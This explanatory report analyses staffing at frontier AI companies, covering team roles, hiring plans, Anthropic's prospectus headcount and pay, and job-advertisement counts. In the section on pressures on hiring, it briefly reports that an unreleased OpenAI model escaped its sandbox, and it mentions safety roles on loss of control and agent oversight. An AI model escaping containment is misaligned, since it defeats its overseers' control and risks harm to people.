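# Staffing and specialist roles at frontier AI companies as their models grow more capable

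## Who works at a frontier AI company and how its hiring is planned

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic started as small groups of researchers and engineers. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and OpenAI had 375 that February, according to The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha, 2023). By May 2026, Anthropic had around 3,000, according to The Information's organisation chart (2026). Both companies now also hire economists, lawyers, salespeople, data-centre engineers and staff who deal with governments. They also give part of their work to AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

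The companies may have created these jobs when they did because more capable models bring new dangers and new uses, each of which needs specialists. But a company may also hire because it has customers to serve, a rival is recruiting its staff, a law requires it, or something has gone wrong. Knowing what the staff do and how a company decides to hire them can help explain which reasons apply.

### The groups of staff

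Researchers work out how to train the next model. They spend much of the week writing code, running small experiments and deciding which results deserve a larger and far more expensive run. Some now work on automating these tasks. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* is a job posting for people to build systems that speed up the company's research and eventually conduct it. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

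Engineers write the software that trains and runs the models, and infrastructure staff provide the computers. Infrastructure work extends well beyond programming. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) noted in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that OpenAI hires people to find land with a power supply, and that Anthropic has sought a mechanical engineer to direct the cooling designs that outside firms draw up. Research and engineering overlap, so a count of "researchers" depends on how the person counting defines the term. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells applicants that its engineers do a lot of research, that its researchers do a lot of engineering, and that all of its papers have engineers among their authors.

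Safety teams study, test for or reduce harm from the models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* describes the work of the company's Preparedness team, which tracks severe risks from new capabilities. The team monitors and predicts what models can do, keeps safeguards on track to meet extreme threats, and coordinates the response. Other safety staff handle individual cases of misuse, some of them on weekend shifts. A separate security group protects the company and its systems from intruders. Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* describes a team that builds security infrastructure and works with research and product staff on safer ways of developing software.

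Policy staff deal with governments and develop the company's positions on law. A few do longer-range research, such as those on OpenAI's small Strategic Futures team. A "model policy manager" has a different job, writing the rules for a model's behaviour. Economists and other social scientists study the effects of AI outside the company. The *Economist* role at OpenAI involves using large datasets to study labour markets, firms' behaviour, market dynamics and the wider economy.

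Product staff turn a model into something people can use. Product managers choose what to build, designers lay it out, and software engineers keep it running. One Anthropic post, *Engineering Manager, Claude Services*, involves leading the engineers behind the web, desktop and mobile versions of Claude.ai. Go-to-market staff include account directors, who sell, and technical staff such as forward deployed engineers, who help customers fit the model into their businesses. Legal and finance staff negotiate contracts, keep the accounts and set budgets. Contractors fall outside all these groups. OpenAI manages them through a separate "extended workforce" programme, and headcount, the number of people a company employs on a given date, usually excludes them.

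OpenAI's careers page listed 795 openings on 24 October 2026, each with a team label. About 70 were in Technical Success, which helps customers use the models, and about 40 were in Sales. Safety Systems had 15, and Global Affairs, the policy team, had six. The labels are only a rough guide to the work, since OpenAI listed a data scientist role for Preparedness under Data Science and a "Safety Transparency Editor" under Marketing.

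Seventeen of OpenAI's openings had "cyber" in the title, across ten teams. Safety Systems wanted a researcher on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The team for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, wanted engineers for security products. Other openings were for a member of a red team, which plays the attacker, and for operations staff to deal with critical harms. Sales wanted an account director, Technical Success wanted architects and engineers in several countries, and the government business wanted people in Washington. The models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software had created work in nearly every part of the company, including work to limit that ability and to sell it.

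### From budget to start date

Finance staff begin a hiring plan by turning the company's goals for the year into a number of employees and a budget to pay them. OpenAI's *Workforce Planning Manager* (2025), posted that September, advertised for the company's first dedicated planner, who would take part in annual and quarterly planning and forecast growth, departures and office space. The planner would also create consistent definitions of headcount across the company. OpenAI presumably had none before, which is a reason to be careful with its older figures.

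The number of salespeople a company needs can be simple to calculate. In an invented example, a company that wants $600 million in new sales and expects $4 million from each salesperson needs 150 salespeople, plus replacements for those who will leave. Anthropic's job posting for a *Workforce Planning Lead, People Analytics* mentions this type of model, "revenue per AE" (account executive). A separate finance role at Anthropic covers both revenue goals and sales capacity. Safety researchers and economists have no sales figures, so the size of their teams probably depends more on debate among the company's leaders.

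Managers then divide the budget into approved posts. Each post has a team, a location and a pay range, and it can stay unfilled for months. Recruiters can run only so many searches at once, so OpenAI's planner compares their capacity with demand to settle "which roles to open and when". The company advertises a post only after that decision. Interviews follow, then an offer, which needs its own approvals, and then a start date. OpenAI's *Enterprise Systems Manager, Recruiting Systems* is a post for looking after the software behind these later steps, and OpenAI lists offers, approvals and start dates among the things that need priority repair.

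A company adds a new employee to its headcount on their start date. By then, the decision to create the job may be two or three quarters old, and the pressure that led to it may have passed.

Managers may change the hiring plan at any point by bringing a post forward, leaving it empty, merging it with another, abolishing it or giving its work to AI. Anthropic's planner compares the plan with actual hiring, reviews and adjusts it regularly, and helps with reorganisations and new teams, while the company's finance staff track the gap between budget and spending. OpenAI has sought a head of personnel operations to automate the paperwork when people join, change jobs or leave, using the company's own technology. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported a company figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, which measures how much the agents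 work but not how many posts OpenAI decided not to fill.

Outsiders often can't tell from job listings alone why a post has disappeared. In August 2026 OpenAI listed 750 openings, including the economist post, which was gone from the page by late October. OpenAI may have hired an economist, dropped the idea or folded the work into another job.

### Five pressures on the plan

A new model capability creates new work for staff, who have to find out how far it extends, build protections against its misuse and decide whether to offer it to customers.

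Revenue affects hiring more directly, because it pays salaries and customers need attention. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), published on 6 December, relayed a report that OpenAI wanted its employees to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of a larger user base. Investors' money has the same effect on hiring but acts earlier, because it lets a company pay people before sales arrive.

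The companies also compete for staff. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, according to The Information's chart. A rival's offer can force a company to raise pay, hire a good candidate before it has an opening, or replace people it had expected to keep.

Law and politics can make a company appoint someone to a named post, and they can also create a less formal need for staff. In October 2026, OpenAI was looking for a lawyer to work on European regulation and someone to lead its dealings with the US Congress.

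Finally, an incident can put pressure on staffing. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A company can reassign staff within days of such an event, much faster than it can hire, so headcount figures may not show the response at all.

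### Telling the pressures apart

These pressures tend to rise together, because a better model sells more, attracts competitors, alarms legislators and can do more damage when it fails. The companies' own strategies also link them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core business plan and that rivals will defeat the company if the plan fails. If that reading is right, when Anthropic hires a researcher to automate research, it is responding to capability, revenue and competition at once, and the post can't be attributed to only one of them.

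One safety job at OpenAI shows why it is hard to tell whether growing AI capability prompted a hire. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced internal goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 13 March 2026 the company advertised for a *Researcher, Loss of Control*, at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. A listing for a Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety later appeared with the same pay range and a summary that still mentions loss of control, so it is very likely the same job under a new name. The order of events fits the capability explanation well, since the company expected AI to take over research and then looked for someone to make that safe. But in May 2026 IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, which discussed the job alongside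 Altman's goals, also noted that a sale of shares was months away and that investors would be watching how OpenAI described the risk. The advertisement also gives only the latest date by which OpenAI had decided to hire, because the approval came earlier and is not public.

Stronger evidence that capability drives hiring would be a dated test result followed within weeks by a new post in a team that sells nothing, at a time when no revenue, rule or recent accident could explain the hire. Cases where these pressures would lead to different hiring decisions are also useful. If sales fall while models keep improving, a company that hires for capability should protect its safety posts and cut elsewhere. If a law is the cause, several companies, including those with weaker models, should create similar posts around the date it takes effect.

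OpenAI roughly doubled its staff in 2023, from 375 to 770. Pasricha found that Synthesia, a video-creation company that did not train frontier models, grew at the same rate, from 139 people to 300, and thought fast hiring unsurprising given how much money AI companies had raised. Four companies in one year are weak evidence, and Anthropic grew faster than the other three. Still, since Synthesia also doubled, OpenAI's growth need not be explained by frontier capability.

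The effect of an incident on hiring is harder to isolate. In September 2026, after the summer's escape, OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* described a team that turns real-world failures into training signals for its agents. The team could have started this work in response to the escape, but the wording would fit equally well if it had been doing the work for a year. Only a copy of the advertisement from before the escape could show which is true.

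### The public evidence

Outsiders have six main kinds of evidence about staffing, and each can establish something different:

- Company announcements establish that a post exists, who holds it and what its official duties are, as when OpenAI named Aaron Chatterji its first chief economist.
- Executives' statements establish what leaders intended, or wanted others to expect, on a particular day; Altman said of his research goals that "we may totally fail".
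- Job advertisements establish that a company was looking for someone to do a described task, though one listing may lead to ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson caution.
- Press organisation charts establish who held authority at a given date; The Information's chart of Anthropic covers 64 people, including directors and members of an oversight body.
- Online career profiles establish when named people say they joined, changed title or left, for those who keep a profile up to date.
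- Filings with a securities regulator establish what a company will state about its staff and plans when it is legally answerable for false statements.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it submitted on 26 October, is still the company's own account. According to notices on its cover, the preliminary prospectus is incomplete and may change, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged its accuracy.

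## Anthropic's growth in staff, as its stock-market filing reports it

Anthropic employed about 5,300 people on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives both counts from the company's prospectus. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, summarises Business Insider's coverage, which also includes the September count.

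The first version of the prospectus, from 26 October, had financial statements only up to June. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) extended them to the end of September. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the accounts for 2026 are unaudited.

### How fast the staff grew

Anthropic's staff grew from 940 to 5,300 in 21 months, a 5.6-fold increase. That is about two and a half doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 5.64 is 2.495), or one about every 8.4 months on average.

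Anthropic grew faster than this when it was small. The Information counted 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 late that year, a doubling time of less than seven months. Staff grew to 940 over the following year or so, with a doubling time of a little over seven months. OpenAI took nine or ten months to double that year, from 375 to 770. Anthropic's hiring has slowed slightly in percentage terms, but its net gain in staff rose from about 640 in 2024 to about 4,360 in the next 21 months, or some 208 a month.

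Outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's staff in mid-2026 ranged from 2,500 to about 5,000. A press organisation chart put the number at around 3,000 in May. *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation*, a guide for traders from the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, listed 2,500 after the company's confidential filing of 1 June. At the end of June, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) assumed about 5,000 in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* gives the same number, possibly from the same source.

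| Date | Anthropic's staff | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | Prospectus, through EconoTimes |
| May 2026 | around 3,000 | Press organisation chart |
| June 2026 | 2,500 | BitMEX |
| June 2026 | about 5,000 | Tunguz |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | Prospectus, through EconoTimes |

Steady growth between the two prospectus figures would have put the staff at about 3,700 in the middle of May and 4,100 at the end of June, between the high and low estimates. BitMEX's estimate implies that Anthropic more than doubled within four months, while Tunguz's implies that it added only 300 people over the summer, or 100 a month, after averaging about 225 a month until then. The low figures may have been out of date when they appeared, as is common for a company growing by more than a quarter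 every three months.

OpenAI's staff count of 770 is about three years old, so it is useful as history but not for comparing the company's present size with Anthropic's 5,300.

### Revenue per employee

Anthropic took in $6.6 million of revenue per employee, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The figure is revenue over the previous 12 months divided by the latest headcount. Among ten large American media and technology companies on the article's chart, only Nvidia had more, at $7.2 million.

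Most of this can be rebuilt from the accounts. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $1.16 billion a year earlier. The third quarter added $16.96 billion, bringing the nine-month total to $33.24 billion. Multiplying $6.6 million per employee by 5,300 employees gives about $35.0 billion for the full 12 months, so revenue in the last quarter of 2025 should be about $1.7 billion. That is plausible, because it falls between the $1.38 billion of the quarter before and the $4.73 billion of the quarter after. Rounding in the ratio and the headcount could change the estimate by several hundred million dollars.

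The closing headcount of 5,300 is a poor divisor for the year's revenue, because many of those people weren't there for most of the year. An average would be better, but it requires the headcount at the start of the period, on 30 September 2025. EconoTimes reported that revenue per employee was then $1.4 million. Revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was $2.55 billion, and the last quarter of 2024 is very unlikely to have added more than $0.6 billion, given how fast sales were rising. Dividing the twelve-month total by $1.4 million gives a staff of between 1,800 and 2,200. Steady growth from 940 would give 1,970 for the same date, so 2,000 is a reasonable estimate. The agreement also gives some support to the figure of 940.

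| Revenue | Staff | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| $35.0 billion, the 12 months to September 2026 | 5,300, the closing figure | $6.6 million |
| $35.0 billion, the 12 months to September 2026 | 3,650, halfway between opening and closing | $9.6 million |
| $67.8 billion, the third quarter times four | 5,300, the closing figure | $12.8 million |

Using the average headcount raises the result by nearly half. If the staff grew by a steady percentage, the true average was nearer 3,400 and the ratio about $10.3 million. Either ratio would put Anthropic ahead of Nvidia, unless Nvidia's own staff had grown at a similar rate. The estimate of 2,000 also means that at least 3,300 of the 5,300 staff, more than three in five, had been at the company for less than a year.

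杨's summary gives an equivalent ratio of $3.2 million for Meta, which has about 67,000 employees, and $2.5 million for Google. The Google figure covers the whole company, including Google DeepMind, so it does not show DeepMind's own revenue or staffing. According to 杨, Anthropic told investors that the density of talent matters more than the amount of it.

Other features of the business help explain the high ratio. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Fried reported, and the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue over nine months. Anthropic can sell a great deal through other companies' channels, and to a few very large buyers, without a proportionately large salesforce. Existing customers were also spending far more. Rijo put the company's net revenue retention, which compares what the same customers spend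 from one year to the next, at about 900%.

Over the year to September 2026, Anthropic's staff grew much less than its revenue: staff grew by roughly 2.7 times, while trailing revenue rose between 11 and 14 times. Revenue may still have determined how quickly particular departments, such as sales, hired, and it certainly made the hiring affordable. But Anthropic's fastest growth in percentage terms came in 2023, when, according to 杨, personnel costs were more than twice its revenue, so investors must have paid for much of that hiring.

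### What drove the pay bill

Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reported, and its computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion, about 2.8 times as much. Tunguz had expected Anthropic to spend roughly $10 billion on computing in all of 2026, and it nearly reached that total in the first six months.

Personnel costs rose 486% from a year earlier, which implies an increase of about $2.6 billion from about $540 million in the first half of 2025. Anthropic linked a $1.9 billion rise in stock-based pay and a $510 million rise in cash pay to the growth in headcount. Together, these make up more than 90% of the increase.

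Headcount can explain only part of the rise in personnel expenses. If it doubled every 8.4 months, the average workforce in the first half of 2026 would have been about 2.7 times that of a year before. At the same cost per person, personnel expenses would have reached about $1.45 billion. They were more than double that, so the average cost of an employee must also have more than doubled. The most likely cause is the rise in the value of Anthropic's shares. A company normally records a stock award at its value on the day of the grant, so each new award was more expensive than the last. A shift towards more senior or more sought-after recruits could also have raised the average.

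Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated that each employee cost $106,920 a month in the third quarter. Of the $1.7 billion, $1.1 billion was stock-based pay, according to 杨. That leaves roughly $600 million for salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, or about $38,000 a month per employee. Kabir used the headcount at the end of the quarter, so the average cost per person employed during the quarter was somewhat higher.

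The quarter's bill was only about 8% above the quarterly average for the first half, which is surprising for a company supposedly still adding more than 25% to its staff every three months. The totals could reflect either slower hiring over the summer, which would match Tunguz's high estimate for June, or unusually large stock charges in the first half.

Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, but did not attribute it to pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported total operating expenses of $17.5 billion, so personnel costs of $1.7 billion were about a tenth of the total. The company attributed the $567 million loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. It also cited a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, which is related to staff but must be counted separately from the personnel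 costs because it is larger than they are.

Anthropic calculated that its monthly internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, passed its monthly personnel expense, excluding stock pay, in April 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*). Anthropic doesn't pay list price for its own model, so the figure measures how much it uses Claude, not what it saves on wages.

### What the totals leave out

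The total of 5,300 staff covers the whole company, including researchers who train models, account executives, lawyers and members of the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. In their accounts of the filing, EconoTimes, 杨 and Nolan don't break down staff by function or give a figure for spending on safety.

Without a breakdown by team, the growth rate is weak evidence for any theory of why Anthropic hires. Staff could have grown 5.6-fold because every team grew at the same rate, or because Anthropic built a large sales organisation while its safety teams only doubled. Anthropic doesn't divide its personnel expenses by team either. Even if it did, they would not show how much it spends on safety, because safety research also uses computing, which costs the company far more than its staff do.

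The filing's material on safety is mostly about risk and governance. In the November amendment, Anthropic added wording about its safety framework, quoted by Rijo, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. This forecast about its models doesn't commit the company to any number of staff. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He was judging the tone of a document written for investors, and that tone doesn't show how much the company spends on safety.

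### Wealth and the problem of keeping people

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that, at that price, employees' options and restricted stock units (promises of shares that usually arrive in stages while the employee stays) covered stock worth about $232.5 billion. That is an average of $43.9 million for each of 5,300 workers, before subtracting what employees must pay to turn options into shares. Holdings also differ greatly between early and recent recruits. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reported that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more.

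Such stock awards can keep employees at the company while some of their shares have yet to vest. Once employees can sell their shares, they can easily afford to leave, and the early hires who know the most about the company's models have the least financial need to stay.

Anthropic is also creating a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects a majority of the directors. Rapid hiring therefore changes who has a say in the company.

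Before the prospectus appeared, chief executive Dario Amodei had reportedly worried that the money would make it harder to retain people committed to Anthropic's mission. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported in August that interviewers had begun asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on the anonymous workplace site Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy.

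## What the companies' job advertisements show

Job advertisements give a title and describe the work, so they help show whether Anthropic was mostly adding researchers or salespeople, which the headcount in its prospectus doesn't. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson collected the openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind for Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on the AI industry. They sorted the openings by type of work and, for Anthropic and OpenAI, compared some of the shares with those from a year earlier.

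| Share of openings | Anthropic, a year before | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year before | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Customer adoption (part of go-to-market) | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

Go-to-market had become the largest category at both companies. Its share had risen by ten percentage points at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic, and customer-adoption jobs, the technical part of the category, accounted for six of those points at each company. By March, these jobs made up about three-fifths of OpenAI's go-to-market openings and a little over a third of Anthropic's. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an earlier count that used Anthropic's Claude Code to classify the advertisements, had found a wider gap in one of these jobs, with 25 openings for forward deployed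 engineers at OpenAI and two at Anthropic.

In November 2026, Makhana Mornings' *What global AI companies are hiring for in India* compared two advertisements for jobs in Bengaluru. OpenAI wanted a manager to hire and coach "architects" who take large customers from evaluating possible uses of a model to running it in production, while sales leads handle the commercial side. Anthropic wanted an architect to assess where Claude would fit in a customer's business, design the connections to its existing systems and write tests of how well the model does the customer's tasks. Anthropic calls this a pre-sales job, although the duties continue after the sale. The job could reasonably count as either sales or engineering.

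Denain and Hutcheson took the growth in adoption jobs as a sign that customers were struggling to make full use of the products. If so, the hiring is indirectly tied to capability, since the models can do more than most businesses have worked out how to use. But the companies could also be hiring simply because they now have more large customers, and the advertisements fit both explanations.

Anthropic had 52% of its sales openings in the United States, 29% in Europe and 19% in Asia-Pacific. OpenAI had 55% in the United States, 21% in Europe and 24% in Asia-Pacific. Anthropic and OpenAI each had ten openings for selling to American government bodies, from defence to state and local government. xAI had one for the US government and two, in London and Dubai, for governments elsewhere.

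### Chips, robots and training data

The openings outside sales differed much more between companies. OpenAI had 21 for its effort to design its own chips, 15 for a consumer device and seven for robotics. The device jobs included a camera engineer and someone to get models running on the device itself, so Denain and Hutcheson inferred that it would be portable and have a camera. Google DeepMind had nine openings in robotics, apparently for a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, and two for glasses that overlay images on the wearer's view. Anthropic had no chip openings, and its product jobs were mostly for improving what it already sold. It also had openings for three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts, because it depends on outside firms to build the facilities.

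Some research and engineering openings concerned training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises a task and receives a score. One Anthropic team builds these environments and manages the vendors who supply them, and another, called Universes, makes realistic settings for tasks that take many steps. OpenAI was looking for researchers to train models through self-play and simulators. Progress in AI creates this work because models that can handle longer tasks need longer ones to practise on.

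xAI had 27 openings in human data, the work of labelling examples and judging answers for use in training. The other three companies had no dedicated openings of this kind. They also need human labelling, but they tend to buy it from contractors or recruit for it less visibly, so the comparison reveals who employs the labellers and very little about how much labelling each company uses.

### Turning shares into numbers

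Denain and Hutcheson didn't publish OpenAI's total number of openings, but the 21 chip openings were 3% of it, which implies a total of about 700. Because the 3% is rounded, the true total could be anywhere from 600 to 840. Research, at 7%, would account for about 49 openings, or between 39 and 63 allowing for rounding in both percentages. Go-to-market would account for about 196, four times as many as research.

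Later counts support a total of around 700. *What frontier AI labs*, an anonymous analysis of advertisements at 25 AI developers in May 2026, counted 195 go-to-market openings at OpenAI, or 29% of the company's openings, which implies about 670 in all. *OpenAI hiring trends*, by FirstIn, a service that alerts job-seekers to new posts, counted 749 on 21 August, and OpenAI's own page listed 795 in October. Rocketlist's *The AI Hiring Index* gives a much higher figure of 952 in July, but it may have counted a job once for every city on the advertisement.

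The same arithmetic works for Anthropic. In May it had 43 openings in finance and corporate development, about 10% of its total according to *What frontier AI labs*, so the total was about 430. If research was still 12% of openings, as in March, about 52 openings were for research. The two companies were therefore advertising roughly the same number of research jobs, although research was a much larger share of Anthropic's openings.

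The number of openings in a field can also rise while its share falls. Suppose a company has 200 openings, 40 of them in research, and a year later has 500, 60 of them in research. The research share has dropped from 20% to 12%, but the company is trying to fill 50% more research jobs. Something like this probably happened at Anthropic. Openings outside go-to-market fell from 83% of its total to 69%, so their number rose if the total grew by more than about 20% (83/69 ≈ 1.20). At OpenAI, the total needed to grow by only 14% for their number to rise. Neither company's total for early 2025 is available, but Anthropic's staff more than doubled in the year to September 2026, and it would be odd if its openings had grown by less than 20%.

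Denain and Hutcheson gave no research share for 2025 either, so their figures show that research was a small part of the openings in March 2026, but not that its share had shrunk.

### How many hires an advertisement stands for

Denain and Hutcheson cautioned that openings describe the jobs a company is trying to fill, not the staff it has or the number it will hire. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet.

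Anthropic's growth suggests that many of its job advertisements lead to several hires, or that it hires many people without advertising. The company added roughly 3,300 people in the year to September 2026, or 275 a month, while running perhaps 430 advertisements at a time. If each advertisement led to one hire, Anthropic would have had to fill the average opening within about seven weeks, and faster still to replace people who left. Some jobs are filled that quickly, but it seems less likely that the average one was.

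Some of OpenAI's job advertisements stay up for years. In August 2026, FirstIn found that one for a researcher in "Robustness & Safety Training" had been open for 3.2 years and one for an alignment researcher for two years. The ten longest-running advertisements were all for technical jobs. FirstIn suggested that a job may stay open for months because of a high bar, poor pay or a lack of willing candidates. For an advertisement that has been up for three years, it seems at least as likely that OpenAI keeps it open to hire good applicants whenever it finds them. The list may include no sales jobs partly because much of the sales hiring is recent.

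Long-running advertisements can make a one-day count overstate or understate a role's share of hiring. A company might have ten sales posts that it fills and replaces every two months, and ten research posts that stay up all year. On any given day, research is half of the openings. If every advertisement leads to one hire, the company hires 60 salespeople and ten researchers that year, so the count overstates research. If each research post instead leads to ten hires, the company hires 100 researchers and still 60 salespeople, so the count understates research. Nobody can say which error is larger without knowing the number of hires per post.

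Repeated counts of job advertisements would show when a role appears and how long it lasts. Companies delete old advertisements, so someone has to save them while they are online. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, last updated in November 2026, Epoch AI now archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings every day.

The experience that companies require is easier to compare than the number of hires. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, June 2026) found that technical posts at American frontier companies required 5.5 years of experience on average, against 1.6 at Chinese ones. Even among posts that stated a figure, the Chinese average was only 3.4 years. The gap is partly because Chinese companies recruit directly from universities for nearly 20% of their engineering openings.

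Anthropic increasingly prefers experienced staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which uses the company's own records, reports that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Advertisements for juniors dropped especially sharply after December 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company was hiring more people with long experience "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before" (quoted in The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*).

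### Counting safety jobs

Denain and Hutcheson published no separate figures for safety, policy or economics. Small specialisms are hard to see in percentages anyway. One economist post among 700 openings is about 0.14%, and OpenAI's policy team had six openings in October, less than 1% of the company's total.

Other counts do separate safety, but they don't all include the same jobs in it. *What frontier AI labs* classed 58 of OpenAI's openings in May as trust and safety, nearly 9% of the total. In October, only 15 openings on OpenAI's own page, or 2%, were labeled Safety Systems. OpenAI may have cut back, but internet companies also usually use "trust and safety" to mean work against fraud and abuse, so the larger figure probably includes jobs on several other teams. *What frontier AI labs* also found six openings in safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Those six and another 20 in research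 made up 39% of the company's openings, which implies a total of about 67.

Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July for preventing dangerous misuse of its models, with pay mostly in the middle to upper $200,000s. A company spokesperson said the titles name the exact harm to help the company find the right candidates. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reported an advertisement from March of that year for a "policy manager" for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, at $245,000 to $285,000. The job is about how AI systems handle information on such weapons, but anyone sorting by title alone could easily mistake it for government relations.

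Observers have also drawn different conclusions about why Anthropic hires such people. Axios presented the misuse openings as the company spending money to act on its beliefs. *What frontier AI labs* grouped 21% of Anthropic's openings under compliance and described them as a requirement for selling to large companies and governments. The two groups of jobs may well overlap. A bank that buys Claude and a researcher worried about chemical weapons both want it to be hard to misuse, so Anthropic could write the same advertisement for either reason.

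Counts of existing staff vary even more. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026) gave what she called a rough estimate of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she estimated that about 373 of more than 11,000 people (3.4%) worked full-time on safety, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. That leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, so it is doubtful that she applied the same definition to all four companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* used a much narrower definition, counting only people doing full-time technical research on AI safety, and listed 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind.

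| Count | Date | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | 2025 | Full-time technical safety staff | OpenAI 15, Google DeepMind 30 |
| Olson, through Mentat | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff at four companies | About 373, of whom about 200 at OpenAI |
| *What frontier AI labs* | May 2026 | Openings in trust and safety; in safety and alignment | OpenAI 58; Google DeepMind 6 |
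| Axios | July 2026 | Openings to prevent dangerous misuse | Anthropic 32 |
| OpenAI's careers page | October 2026 | Openings with the label Safety Systems | OpenAI 15 |

The two staff figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13. The estimates are only about a year apart, so the difference must come mostly from the definitions used. None of these figures can show whether safety hiring rose as models improved, because no two of them measure the same thing at different dates.

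### Ordinary software firms, or hidden research hiring?

OpenAI advertises four go-to-market jobs for every research job, which makes it look like an ordinary software company with a finished product to sell. But the advertisements may not reflect its overall hiring if companies find salespeople through advertisements and researchers through personal contacts and direct offers.

Some of the imbalance comes from how each business is organised. Google DeepMind had barely one go-to-market opening in May because, as Denain and Hutcheson pointed out, Google's existing salesforce sells its models. Wu and colleagues found only one sales post among 47 at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer backed by an investment firm. A company can train advanced models and advertise almost no sales jobs if someone else finds its customers or funds it. This is strong evidence that go-to-market hiring follows the need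 for revenue, regardless of what the models can do. But go-to-market hiring doesn't fully explain the low research share. Leaving out those openings raises research's share from 7% to about 10% at OpenAI and from 12% to 17% at Anthropic, whereas research made up about 30% of all openings at Google DeepMind, even without the safety jobs.

Some evidence suggests that companies recruit technical staff outside advertisements. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). Frontier companies do hire from one another, but these engineers may still have answered advertisements. OpenAI's years-old research job posts are better evidence, since one post could account for dozens of hires.

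Anthropic's employment records avoid this problem because they include everyone it hired, by whatever route. Wilmers and colleagues found that the technical share of staff fell from 61% to 56%, as hiring in sales, finance and recruiting outpaced technical hiring. Hidden recruitment can't explain that fall. The fall was small, though, and the company had tripled in size in a year. If the shares cover the same year, then for every 100 employees at the start there were 300 at the end, and technical staff rose from 61 to 168. Technical staff grew 2.75-fold and other staff about 3.4-fold, but more than half of the people added were technical. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study as saying that technical hiring "has continued growing in absolute terms".

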